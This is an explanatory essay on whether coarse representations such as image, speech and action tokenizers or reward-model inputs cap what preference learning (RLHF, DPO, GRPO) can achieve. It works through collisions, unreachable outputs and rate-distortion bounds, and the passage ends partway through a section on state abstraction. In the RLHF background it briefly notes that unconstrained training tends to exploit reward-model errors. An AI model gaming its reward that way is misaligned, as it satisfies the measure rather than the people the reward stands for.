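# Can the granularity of a model's representation limit which preferences it can learn?

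## Preferences, feedback and learned tokenizers

Preference learning trains an AI model on human judgements about which of its outputs is better. It is a standard part of making chatbots, and developers also apply it to models that produce images, speech or robot movements. Many of these models work on a shortened description of a picture or sound, often a list of entries from a finite codebook. The description leaves out some differences, so two photographs that a person could easily tell apart may end up with the same one. It is then unclear whether the model could ever learn a preference for one photograph over the other.

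A representation here means the form in which a model holds an input, an internal state or an output. Its granularity is how many differences it keeps apart, and which ones. Researchers have seldom framed the question this way. Most of the relevant work had another purpose, such as compressing images or recommending products, and it supports at least four views: that a coarse representation sets a fixed limit on what feedback can achieve, that what a representation keeps matters more than its size, that human feedback is the tighter limit, and that coarseness can help. Judging between them requires some understanding of how comparisons train a model and how a tokenizer turns a picture into a list of numbers.

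### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference here is a ranking of outputs that answer the same request. A typical record contains a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When someone asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record does not show whether they chose it for the name, the caution or the length. Datasets may also contain longer rankings, ratings or written critiques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all these labels are judgements, not ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree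 and an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

To turn such verdicts into something a computer can maximise, most methods assume that each response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between two scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring response is preferred with a probability of 73 per cent, and with a gap of three points, 95 per cent. Adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

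A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to supply these scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's final hidden state (the list of numbers it produces after processing the prompt and response) into a single score. Training adjusts the weights until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. Liu and colleagues write the score as r = η·φ, where φ is the list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B) and η is a list of weights. The predicted winner therefore depends on η·[φ(A) − φ(B)].

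If two responses produce the same φ, the bracket is zero and the predicted probability is one half, whatever the weights and however many people preferred A. In practice, though, developers train the whole network along with η, so two responses that once shared the same φ can come to have different values of φ. Training cannot separate them if they are already identical in the input that the network receives.

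Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of human judgment. The model being trained, now called the policy, generates responses by choosing words or codes. The reward model scores these responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to exploit errors in the reward model, so the objective subtracts a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, was the dominant algorithm in the early large systems. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer "post-training" process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks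 with checkable answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = πref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here πref is the reference model, π* the ideal policy, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z. The Z terms cancel between two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's probabilities can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training becomes classification of pairs. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and it is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. The formula for π* multiplies the reference probability,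 so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability under any finite reward.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps reinforcement learning but reduces the computing resources it needs. PPO normally uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares responses with one another. For each question, the policy samples a group of outputs (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), a reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and the update makes the two lower-scoring responses less likely and the two higher-scoring ones more likely. If all four score the same, the update favors none of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese company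 that developed GRPO, also used it for the general-purpose model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

In the DeepSeekMath experiments, reinforcement learning improved the model's score when it was scored on its most frequent answer among several samples, but not when one correct answer among the samples was enough. Training had made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. This comparison covered one model with seven billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, so it does not settle what reinforcement learning can do in general. The result is consistent with the algebra of the penalised objective, which redistributes probability among outputs that the reference model could already produce.

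### How a learned tokenizer works

A tokenizer turns raw data into a sequence of discrete symbols. For images, sound and robot actions, the tokenizer is commonly learned and consists of an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder. Most learned tokenizers follow the design of the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017).

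In their example, the encoder, a neural network, converts an image 128 pixels square into a 32×32 grid of vectors (short lists of numbers). The quantizer compares each vector with the 512 vectors in a codebook, picks the nearest and records its index. The resulting grid of 1,024 indices is the image's code. The decoder, another network, looks up the codebook vectors for those indices and builds an image from them. Once the tokenizer is finished, a separate model can learn to produce new grids of indices. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an image generator, LlamaGen, that works this way. A network built like a language model chooses the indices one after another, and the decoder turns the complete grid into pixels. In preference learning, the network that chooses the indices is the policy.

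The nearest-vector step discards information. Suppose a codebook has entries at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and in one cell of the grid the encoder produces (0.1, 0.2) for one image and (0.4, −0.1) for another. Both vectors map to (0, 0), so later stages can't tell them apart from the index alone. If the two images' vectors map to the same entry in every cell, the images share a code, which is a collision. Conversely, an image is an unreachable output if no sequence of codes decodes to it.

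Three terms make up the training loss. In the notation of Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, with x the original, x̂ the reconstruction, z the encoder's output and c the chosen codebook vector, it is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − c‖² + w‖z − sg[c]‖²

The symbol sg marks a quantity that the update treats as constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises differences between the original and decoded images. The middle term pulls the codebook vector towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output near the chosen vector, because the output could otherwise change faster than the codebook can adapt. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight w to 0.25 and found that results varied little for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

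The quantizer also obstructs training. A neural network learns from gradients, which express how the loss would change if each number moved slightly. Moving the encoder's output slightly usually leaves the nearest codebook vector unchanged, so the loss stays the same, while at the boundary between two entries the effect is a sudden jump. Neither case gives the encoder a direction in which to improve. The common workaround, the straight-through estimator, copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output as if the quantizer were absent. The copied gradients are biased but still work, according to *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021). *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the copied gradient by the distance between the encoder's output and its codebook vector, multiplied by a measure of how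 sharply the loss curves. A codebook with wide gaps between its entries can therefore make the encoder harder to train as well as discard detail.

Later designs change the quantizer. Residual quantization repeats the lookup on the error left by the previous one, using a new codebook each time, and sums the chosen vectors. Finite scalar quantization has no learned codebook and rounds each of a few numbers to one of a small set of fixed levels.

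Later designs also vary the loss. LlamaGen's tokenizer adds a perceptual term, which compares images through the features of another network, and an adversarial term from a network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from originals. None of these terms measures which of two images a person would prefer. The tokenizer is usually trained before anyone collects preferences, so the differences it preserves are already fixed by then.

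A learned speech code can lose details that listeners care about. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings of 109 speakers, with a code 64 times smaller than the waveform. The reconstructions kept the words but altered the prosody, the melody and rhythm of the voice. The researchers considered this a success because the model had isolated the content of speech without any linguistic instruction. The same change would be a defect for anyone training a voice assistant on listeners' preferences about tone.

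### The size of a code

The number of bits in a code limits its granularity. Sun and colleagues represent a 512×512-pixel image as a grid of 32×32, or 1,024, tokens, each from a codebook of 16,384 entries. Since 16,384 is 2 to the power of 14, each token takes 14 bits, and the whole code takes 1,024 × 14 = 14,336 bits, or about 0.055 bits for each of the image's 262,144 pixels. An uncompressed image with eight bits for each of three colours uses 24 bits per pixel, about 440 times as much. The 2017 VQ-VAE used more bits per pixel than Sun and colleagues' code: it encoded a smaller image at about 0.56 bits per pixel, making the code about 43 times smaller than the original.

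With 14,336 bits, there are 2^14,336 possible codes, a number with more than four thousand digits. That is easily enough to give every photograph ever taken its own code. There are vastly more possible pixel grids, so some must share a code, but most of those grids are noise that nobody would want to tell apart. The count therefore does not show that any two pictures people care about share a code. The number of options per token is more informative. Each token corresponds to a block of 16×16 pixels and has 16,384 possible values. The decoder can also draw on neighbouring tokens, but a small feature such as a distant face or a line of print has only a handful of tokens to itself.

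This is an upper bound, because some codebook entries may go unused. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports an image tokenizer that used only 11.2 per cent of its 16,384 entries. Rate-distortion theory covers how much error is unavoidable with a given number of bits.

A text tokenizer cuts a string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and joining the pieces ordinarily restores the string exactly. Zhu and colleagues describe converting an image into tokens, by contrast, as lossy compression, generally more severe than converting it into continuous features. Two different images may therefore end up with the same token sequence, while different sentences keep different ones. If a text model's representation is too coarse for some preference, its tokenizer is probably not the cause.

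### Where coarseness can sit

A system trained on preferences can be coarse in the reward model's inputs, the policy's internal representations, or the policy's possible outputs. Each kind of coarseness has different symptoms and remedies.

If a voice assistant's users prefer a warm delivery but its reward model receives only the transcript, a warm reading and a flat reading of the same sentence get the same score. Under GRPO they also get the same adjustment, so training never favours the warm one, even though the policy may be able to produce it. Giving the reward model the audio would remove this obstacle. Switching to DPO would remove the reward model, but it helps only if the policy's codes distinguish the two readings. DPO compares the probabilities that the policy gives to two outputs, so if both recordings have the same code, the term that raises one and the term that lowers the other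 cancel exactly.

A coarse internal representation limits which differences between requests a policy can respond to. If two requests leave the policy in the same internal state, it assigns the same probabilities to every possible answer. For example, if a model receives photographs through a tokenizer that blurs fine print, two medicine packets that differ only in the printed dose would get the same advice. Even if people strongly prefer different advice for the two packets and the reward model scores every answer correctly, the policy can't learn to vary its advice with the dose.

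The remaining case is an output that the policy cannot produce. Suppose the reward model examines finished images in full detail and gives its highest scores to crisp small lettering. If no sequence of codes decodes to crisp lettering, the policy can at best approach it. This defect is also easy to miss. When raters compare only images made by the decoder, they never see the image they would have liked best, and the preference data do not show that it was missing. Adding real photographs to the comparisons would expose the gap to the raters, but training the policy on those photographs would require converting them into codes, which would discard the fine detail that the decoder's images lack.

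### Two kinds of shortfall

A model may fail to satisfy a preference after training because of a limit that would remain even with infinite data and exact optimization, or because it was trained on finite samples. The two failures look much the same from outside. The closest precedent for separating them is *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical comparison of RLHF and DPO. It measures both kinds of gap in terms of a policy's value V, which is the average true reward the policy earns minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

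With infinite data, RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum if the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the ideal behaviour. If only the policy falls short, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO can miss it. If only the reward model falls short, DPO reaches the optimum, while RLHF can miss it. With finite data, the two methods can differ even when neither model falls short. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to roughly (k log d)/n. Their theory concerns which functions a model can compute and does not address codebooks, so applying the distinction to tokenizers extends their work.

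For that purpose, let V* be the value of the best policy when nothing merges any differences. Let VR be the best value that any training method could reach from unlimited, error-free feedback while the system's representations stay as they are, and let V̂ be the value of the policy that training actually delivers. The total shortfall then splits in two:

V* − V̂ = (V* − VR) + (VR − V̂)

V* − VR is the representation limit, the loss that remains even with unlimited, error-free feedback because the representation cannot express the needed difference. VR − V̂ is the learning limit, the loss that remains when the representation could express the difference but training did not find it or the feedback did not convey it.

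Infinite data alone does not distinguish a representation limit from a learning limit. When DPO misses the best available policy and RLHF finds it, the gap between them is a learning limit, because the better policy was available to both. A coarse reward model imposes a representation limit only as long as its scores are the only route from human judgements to the policy. Whether a tokenizer imposes one depends partly on the preferences to be learned. The speech code's loss of prosody matters a good deal to listeners who care how the words sound, but not to those who want only the right words.

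The question is whether, for a given representation and set of human preferences, the representation limit is greater than zero, and whether it is large enough to matter compared with the learning limit.

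## The case that a coarse representation sets a fixed limit

Suppose a tokenizer gives two recordings, A and B, the same code. A model that receives only the code will compute the same result for both, or the same probability of each result if the computation includes random draws. A reward model of any size therefore gives each recording an even chance of being preferred to the other, however many people preferred A.

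The argument assumes that the model has no other access to the recordings and that the encoder doesn't change. Under those conditions, the argument is a proof, and experiments can only show how much the limit matters. Most of the mathematics used to quantify the limit comes from information theory and work on decision-making.

### What a collision costs

The closest treatment concerns reward models for text. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study a reward model that scores responses through a representation φ. They measure its excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts people's verdicts than a model that knew the true share of people preferring each response. For a pair of responses, let p be that true share, p̂ the model's prediction, and p̃ the average of p over all the pairs that φ cannot tell apart from this one.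 The excess loss then splits exactly into two averages of Kullback–Leibler divergences:

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ p̂)]

The left-hand term, which Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, does not contain the model's prediction p̂, so better training cannot reduce it while φ stays fixed. The other term, the agreement cost, arises because a single score per response cannot fit every pattern of pooled preferences, and it can grow as φ becomes finer. A similar decomposition holds for DPO.

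In a worked example, one response beats another with probability 1/3, but the two differ only in a feature that the reward model does not receive. The model therefore gives them the same reward and has to predict 1/2. Its expected log loss on that comparison is about 0.057 nats (0.082 bits) higher than if it predicted 1/3, and training on more comparisons would not reduce this gap.

A collision can also cause errors in comparisons with a third response. Suppose everyone ranks A above C and C above B, and A and B share a code. The reward model must place C above both or below both, so it gets one of C's two comparisons wrong even though C has its own code.

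The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a reward model with access to the full recordings would match a new rater's verdict on 90 per cent of pairs, the rest being pairs on which raters themselves disagree. Suppose also that in 10 per cent of pairs the two recordings share a code. A reward model that reads only codes can match the rater nine times in ten on the other pairs, and has to guess on these:

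0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The model's accuracy is at most 86 per cent. The true limit may be lower, because this calculation leaves out the errors caused in comparisons with third recordings.

The calculation also assumes that raters agree equally often on both kinds of pair. If recordings that share a code sound nearly alike, raters may agree on them only 55 per cent of the time. With overall agreement still at 90 per cent, the collisions then lower the ceiling only to 89.5 per cent. If raters are instead unanimous on those pairs, the ceiling falls to 85 per cent. Researchers have measured the share of colliding pairs for some recommender and speech models, but estimating the effect on the ceiling also requires knowing how often raters agree on those pairs.

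The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1953, which covers any decision based on a record. *Argus* (2026), a paper about software for long-running AI agents, restates it for a full record P and a summary Y = g(P). Anyone who has P can compute Y and make the same decision they would have made from Y, so having P is always at least as good. Having only Y is strictly worse for some decision problem if two full records have the same summary but call for different actions. That problem may not be one anybody cares about. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to use a record, and *Argus* points out that a full record can be too large, stale or contradictory to use efficiently.

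### Outputs that no code produces

Unreachable outputs are a separate problem from collisions. A reward model that takes finished audio as input is unaffected by collisions, but the policy trained with it still cannot produce an unreachable recording. Conversely, the encoder might map recordings A and B to the same code c, while the decoder produces A from c and B from some other code. The policy could then produce both, but a model that relied on the encoder could not distinguish them.

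The two problems coincide if encoding a decoded output always returns the code it came from. Then the decoder can produce at most one of two colliding recordings, and every unreachable output collides with its own reconstruction. The VQ-VAE's training loss doesn't enforce this property, so anyone evaluating a tokenizer has to check for both problems.

Suppose the scores r are free of error, and set aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If y* is the best output of all and d(c) is what the decoder makes of code c, the smallest loss any policy can achieve is

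r(y*) − max r(d(c)), with the maximum taken over all codes c.

How much people lose when a decoder can't produce some outputs depends on how good the best available substitute is. They might lose little even if it can't produce almost any of the possible outputs, but a lot if it can't produce a single one that they badly want.

The picture changes if the decoder is random. Some decoders are diffusion models, which start from noise and can turn one code into many different images. If q(y | c) is the probability that code c yields output y, and π(c) the probability that the policy chooses c, the chance of getting y is

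p(y) = Σ π(c) · q(y | c), summed over all codes c.

Many outputs that a deterministic decoder could never produce now have some chance of appearing, but the policy still can't select them because feedback changes π and leaves q alone. Suppose only one code yields a certain street sign, with crisp lettering 70 per cent of the time and smudged lettering otherwise. Making that code more likely produces more signs of both kinds in the same proportion. If the policy samples the code twice in one GRPO group and gets one sign of each kind, the update rewards the code for the crisp sign and penalises it for the smudged one. Over many samples, the policy can learn only the code's average score.

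A developer can get around this by choosing among finished images. If the system decodes the same code four times and keeps the image that a pixel-based reward model scores highest, the chance of at least one crisp sign is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99 per cent. This works because the selection happens after decoding. It requires four times as much decoding and a decoder that produces the wanted output reasonably often.

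### A ceiling in bits

Information theory extends the argument from identical codes to codes that merely carry too little information. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if the two are independent, and it can never exceed log₂ K bits if Y has only K possible values. Suppose Z depends on X only through Y, as when a decoder receives a code and nothing else. The data-processing inequality, in the form that Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, give it, is then

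I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

No later step can restore information that an earlier one lost. If X is the output a person would ideally want and the policy answers with n tokens from a codebook of K entries, its answer can carry at most n log₂ K bits about X, no matter how good the feedback is.

Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, applies this inequality to robots. The study's tokenizer, OAT, encodes a chunk of 32 consecutive arm movements as eight tokens, each from a codebook of 1,000 entries. This allows 10²⁴ different chunks, or about 80 bits. Each movement consists of seven numbers, so a chunk contains 224, and the code has about a third of a bit for each. Shiba predicted that a better vision network would improve a robot's performance if the robot's actions were continuous, but would hardly improve it if the actions had to be encoded with the codebook.

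The test used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Shiba compared OAT with Diffusion Policy, which generates continuous actions, and replaced a small vision network, ResNet-18, with a richer one, SigLIP. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Actions | Model size | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Medium | 36.4 | 57.6 | 21.2 |
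| Continuous | Large | 44.0 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| Tokenized | Medium | 53.8 | 57.4 | 3.6 |
| Tokenized | Large | 48.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |

The continuous policy gained far more, as predicted. With two other vision networks, the medium continuous policy rose to 62.8 and 63.8 per cent, while the medium tokenized policy scored 44.2 and 51.0 per cent. But the large tokenized policy gained 10.4 points, which should not have happened if the codebook had already been the tightest constraint.

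Enlarging the codebook tests this more directly, but the results are confusing. The gain from the better vision network was 3.6 points with 1,000 entries, 15.2 with 1,920 and 4.0 with 4,375. If the codebook had been limiting the robot, the largest one should have allowed at least as much improvement as the middle one. The 15.2-point gain also came mostly from a drop in the ResNet-18 score, to 42.6 per cent, while the SigLIP score barely changed. Shiba treats the middle result as causal evidence for the bottleneck and attributes the reversal to a known trade-off between a codebook's capacity and how easily a policy can learn to use it. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the pattern, since Shiba reports the best score reached during training and leaves repeated runs with different random seeds to future work. The experiment makes it plausible that better vision helps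 less when actions are tokenized, but it doesn't show that 80 bits is the reason. The robots also learned from demonstrations, so the results aren't direct evidence about preferences.

### From bits to lost utility

A ceiling in bits does not say how much anyone loses by it. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, makes the connection. It starts from a distortion measure d(x, z), the rule that says how bad it is to replace x by z. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion at or below a level D:

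R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

The distortion-rate function D(R), the inverse of the rate-distortion function, gives the smallest average distortion achievable with R bits. Engineers often measure distortion as squared error in pixels or sound samples. For preferences, the natural measure is lost utility, the difference in value to a person between the ideal output and the one they get. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar measure, the square of the reward an action forgoes. With lost utility as the distortion, D(R) is a lower limit on what people lose when only R bits about their wishes can reach the output. The choice of measure matters a great deal, for reasons given in the case for keeping the right differences.

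A simple example shows how fast the loss falls. Suppose people want a voice to speak at some speed between 0 (slowest) and 1 (fastest), all speeds being equally likely to be the ideal one. The loss is the square of the difference between the ideal speed and the actual one, and the model can produce K evenly spaced speeds, each in the middle of an interval of width 1/K. If it always picks the nearest, the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/(2K) and 1/(2K). The average of its square is

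K · ∫ t² dt = 1/(12K²), with t running from −1/(2K) to 1/(2K).

With b bits the model can choose among K = 2^b speeds, so the average loss is 1/(12 · 4^b), and each added bit divides it by four. If people's ideals instead follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the distortion-rate function is

D(R) = σ² · 2^(−2R)

Here too each bit quarters the loss.

| Bits | Speeds available | Average loss, uniform ideals | Smallest loss, Gaussian ideals with σ² = 1 |
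|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0052 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00033 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0000013 | 0.000015 |

The uniform column gives the loss when the model encodes one speed at a time, for which even spacing is best, whereas the Gaussian formula gives the lowest loss any code could achieve, including codes that encode long runs of values together. A model that encodes a single Gaussian value with one bit can reduce the loss only to 0.36, rather than 0.25. Encoding many uniform values together would also lower the losses in that column, but by at most about 30 per cent. The limit therefore exists in both cases, though it is negligible at eight bits.

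This reassuring arithmetic applies only when there is one attribute to express. Each token in LlamaGen's image tokenizer carries 14 bits. If all of them went to a single attribute, like the speed of the voice, the average loss would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the token had to cover 14 independent attributes with one bit each, the losses would add up to 14/48, or about 0.29, a quarter of the total with no information. A small patch of an image that contains a face has many attributes that people care about, so a token with enough bits for one of them may have too few for all of them together.

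### Agents with limited capacity

Dilip Arumugam, Benjamin Van Roy and their collaborators have used this theory to study agents that can't take in everything about their surroundings. The work began with *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each period, their agent chooses a target by weighing the information it would need against the reward it would give up, instead of always trying to find the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent tolerates a distortion of 1, any option will do and it needs no information. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the agent needs more information, up to the amount that identifies the best option.

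The agent's performance depends partly on what it uses its bits to learn. In problems with 50 options, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compared targets computed from rate-distortion theory with a hand-made rule that aimed for the first option whose average reward was within a set margin of the best. The computed targets gave a substantially better trade-off between information and performance.

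Arumugam and Van Roy later extended the approach to tasks with many steps, and defined an agent's capacity as the number of bits, R, that it can acquire and retain about its environment. They bound the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with an ideal agent. Divided by the number of episodes n, the bound is

average regret ≤ √(ΓR/n) + 2(H + 1) · √D(R)

H is the number of steps in an episode, and Γ limits the agent's squared regret per unit of information it gains. D(R) is the distortion-rate function, with distortion measured by errors in the estimated value of actions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, while the second stays the same however long it trains. This resembles the division between a learning limit and a representation limit, although the R bits here are the agent's knowledge of its environment, not a code for its outputs.

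The formula is weaker support for a fixed limit than it looks, because it only gives an upper bound on the agent's loss, and the actual loss could be smaller. For example, an agent's estimates might all be slightly wrong and still rank the best action first, in which case it would lose nothing. The result also assumes that a single Γ works for every episode, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to future work to prove.

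In one of their examples, an agent with little capacity faces N environments at once, and the nth pays at most 1/n per step. The agent can learn the first few, which can pay the most, and ignore the rest because each contributes so little. But the ignored rewards can add up. If there are 1,000 environments and each can pay its maximum, an agent that learns only the first 100 neglects about 31 per cent of the available reward. A tokenizer that discards many minor details could have the same problem, even if losing any one of them would matter little.

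*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) places the bottleneck between an agent's beliefs and its actions. The agent maximises expected utility minus λ times the number of bits its actions carry about its beliefs. In a simulation, it chose among three options whose rewards it believed to average −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each belief. When λ was small, the agent explored all three options. At moderate values of λ it settled on the option with the highest expected reward, and at very high values it chose at random.

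That last result does not follow from the agent's limited capacity. Always choosing the third option carries no information about the agent's beliefs, so it incurs no penalty however heavily information is penalized, and it earns 1 on average. Choosing at random also incurs no penalty, but it earns 0. The likely cause is the algorithm, which starts from equal probabilities and adjusts them in steps that become tiny when λ is large. If it stops after a fixed number of steps, the probabilities are still nearly equal. In that case, a failure of optimization looks like the effect of a bottleneck, and the same confusion could easily arise with a tokenizer.

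### How large the limit has to be

The collision argument proves that a limit exists whenever people care about a difference that the code has lost, but not that the limit is large. In the voice example, 256 speeds leave infinitely many others unreachable, yet the average loss is about one millionth. The limit can vanish if people don't notice small deviations. If every listener is fully satisfied with any speed within 0.01 of their ideal, fifty evenly spaced speeds are enough for everyone, and a larger codebook would bring no benefit.

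Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models. They assume that similar responses have similar value, so any annotator's utilities for two responses a distance s apart differ by at most L·s^α, with α between 0 and 1. If the representation merges only responses within a distance ε of each other, merging causes a mean squared error of at most (L²/4)·ε^(2α) in the predicted win probabilities. With L = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, merging shifts the predicted probabilities by at most five percentage points.

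The assumption fails where a tiny change matters a great deal. Changing only a few pixels in an image of a medicine packet may turn a dose of 10 milligrams into 100, a difference a reader will care about very much. L then has to be very large, which makes the guarantee worthless. People who believe in a serious fixed limit find their best examples in print, faces and tone of voice, where small physical differences carry a lot of meaning.

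Could the policy get round missing outputs by mixing the ones it has? If a listener's ideal speed is 0.3 and the model can produce only 0 and 1, choosing 1 three times in ten gives the right speed on average. Every single recording is still wrong. For a random output Z and an ideal value x,

E[(Z − x)²] = (E[Z] − x)² + Var(Z)

Mixing removes the first term and increases the second. Here it raises the average loss from 0.09, for a model that always uses speed 0, to 0.21. More generally, a policy that maximises average reward gains nothing by mixing, because the average of several codes' scores can't exceed the best of them. But mixing helps with preferences about a whole collection of outputs. If a broadcaster wants three in ten bulletins read in a regional accent, a policy with one code for each accent can meet that preference exactly.

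Continuous outputs do not avoid the problem, because computers store every number with finite precision. Tai (2026) makes this point about robots in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*. OpenVLA, an open model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 levels, so each action takes 56 bits. A continuous action that the hardware resolves to one part in 1,000 in each dimension takes about 70 bits. Both figures are finite, so being finite is not in itself an objection to a code. The gap is much wider for images. An uncompressed picture takes about 440 times as many bits as LlamaGen's code, although much of that difference is redundancy and noise.

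Tai's main theorem also shows that a proven limit may do little to constrain a real system. It bounds the sum of a policy's capability (how much its actions reveal about what an expert would do) and its robustness (roughly, how much of its behaviour stays the same when an attacker alters the image). The task and the attack set this bound, and rounding the actions to discrete levels lowers it. For OpenVLA, however, the general bound is about 1,000 nats above what the model achieves. Tai calls it a ceiling guarantee and does not use it to predict performance. A bound for a particular vision encoder is far tighter, at 86 to 142 nats, but the estimated capability is still only 5 to 9 per cent of it.

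## The case that what a code keeps matters more than its size

Suppose four posters differ only in their background, red or blue, and their lettering, crisp or smudged. A one-bit code can record one of these differences. If it records colour, the two red posters share a code, as do the two blue ones, and a reward model whose only input is the code cannot learn that people prefer crisp lettering. If it records lettering instead, the model can learn that preference fully. Both codes are the same size, but for people who cared only about colour, the first would be the better one.

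Dong and colleagues' embedding loss measures the difference. If everyone prefers crisp lettering and nobody cares about the colour, then on a comparison between a crisp red poster and a smudged red one, the loss is one bit for the colour code and zero for the legibility code.

The number of bits a preference needs therefore depends on the distortion measure. Storing four equally likely posters exactly takes two bits. If two of the posters are legible and only errors in legibility count as distortion, the rate-distortion function gives one bit for no errors and about 0.53 bits for an error rate of one in ten. A preference about m yes-or-no attributes of an image needs at most m bits, however many other attributes the image has.

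Tokenizers are seldom trained to keep the distinctions that preferences depend on. Suppose posters vary in background colour and in whether their lettering is clean or smudged, and a one-bit code can record only one of the two. Each poster has 10,000 pixels, of which 500 are lettering, and the two versions of any pixel differ by 0.5. When the code doesn't tell the decoder which version is right, the decoder minimises squared error by producing the midpoint, which is off by 0.25 either way. A code that records colour leaves a total error of 500 × 0.25², or about 31, while one that records legibility leaves 9,500 × 0.25², or about 594. Training on squared error therefore leads to the colour code, and every decoded poster has half-smudged lettering. A second bit would fix this, but so would a different loss, without any extra bits.

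### Compression that serves decisions

Reinforcement learning has a more developed version of this argument. An agent chooses actions based on its state, which describes its situation. A state abstraction merges some states, so the agent acts on the merged description alone, much as a policy might receive images only as codes.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that rate-distortion theory leaves the choice of what is relevant entirely to the distortion measure. Inverting an image's colours or rotating it produces an enormous pixel error, yet often destroys nothing that anyone needs. The information bottleneck, a method due to Naftali Tishby and colleagues, replaces the distortion measure with a second variable, Y, that the code Z should help to predict. It minimises

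I(X; Z) − μ · I(Z; Y)

where the weight μ sets how much predicting Y matters compared with saving bits. At μ = 0 the code can drop everything. As μ grows, it has to keep whatever bears on Y, but still gains nothing by keeping the rest. In preference learning, raters' verdicts would be a natural choice for Y.

For agents, Abel starts from an expert whose behaviour is worth copying, and looks for the abstraction φ that minimises

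|Sφ| + μ · E[V_E(s) − Vφ(s)]

The first term is the number of merged states. The second is the average value lost when the best policy that uses only those merged states replaces the expert. This is hard to minimise directly, so an algorithm called DIBS (deterministic information bottleneck for state abstraction) works on a substitute:

H(Sφ) + μ · E[KL(π_E(s) ‖ πφ(φ(s)))]

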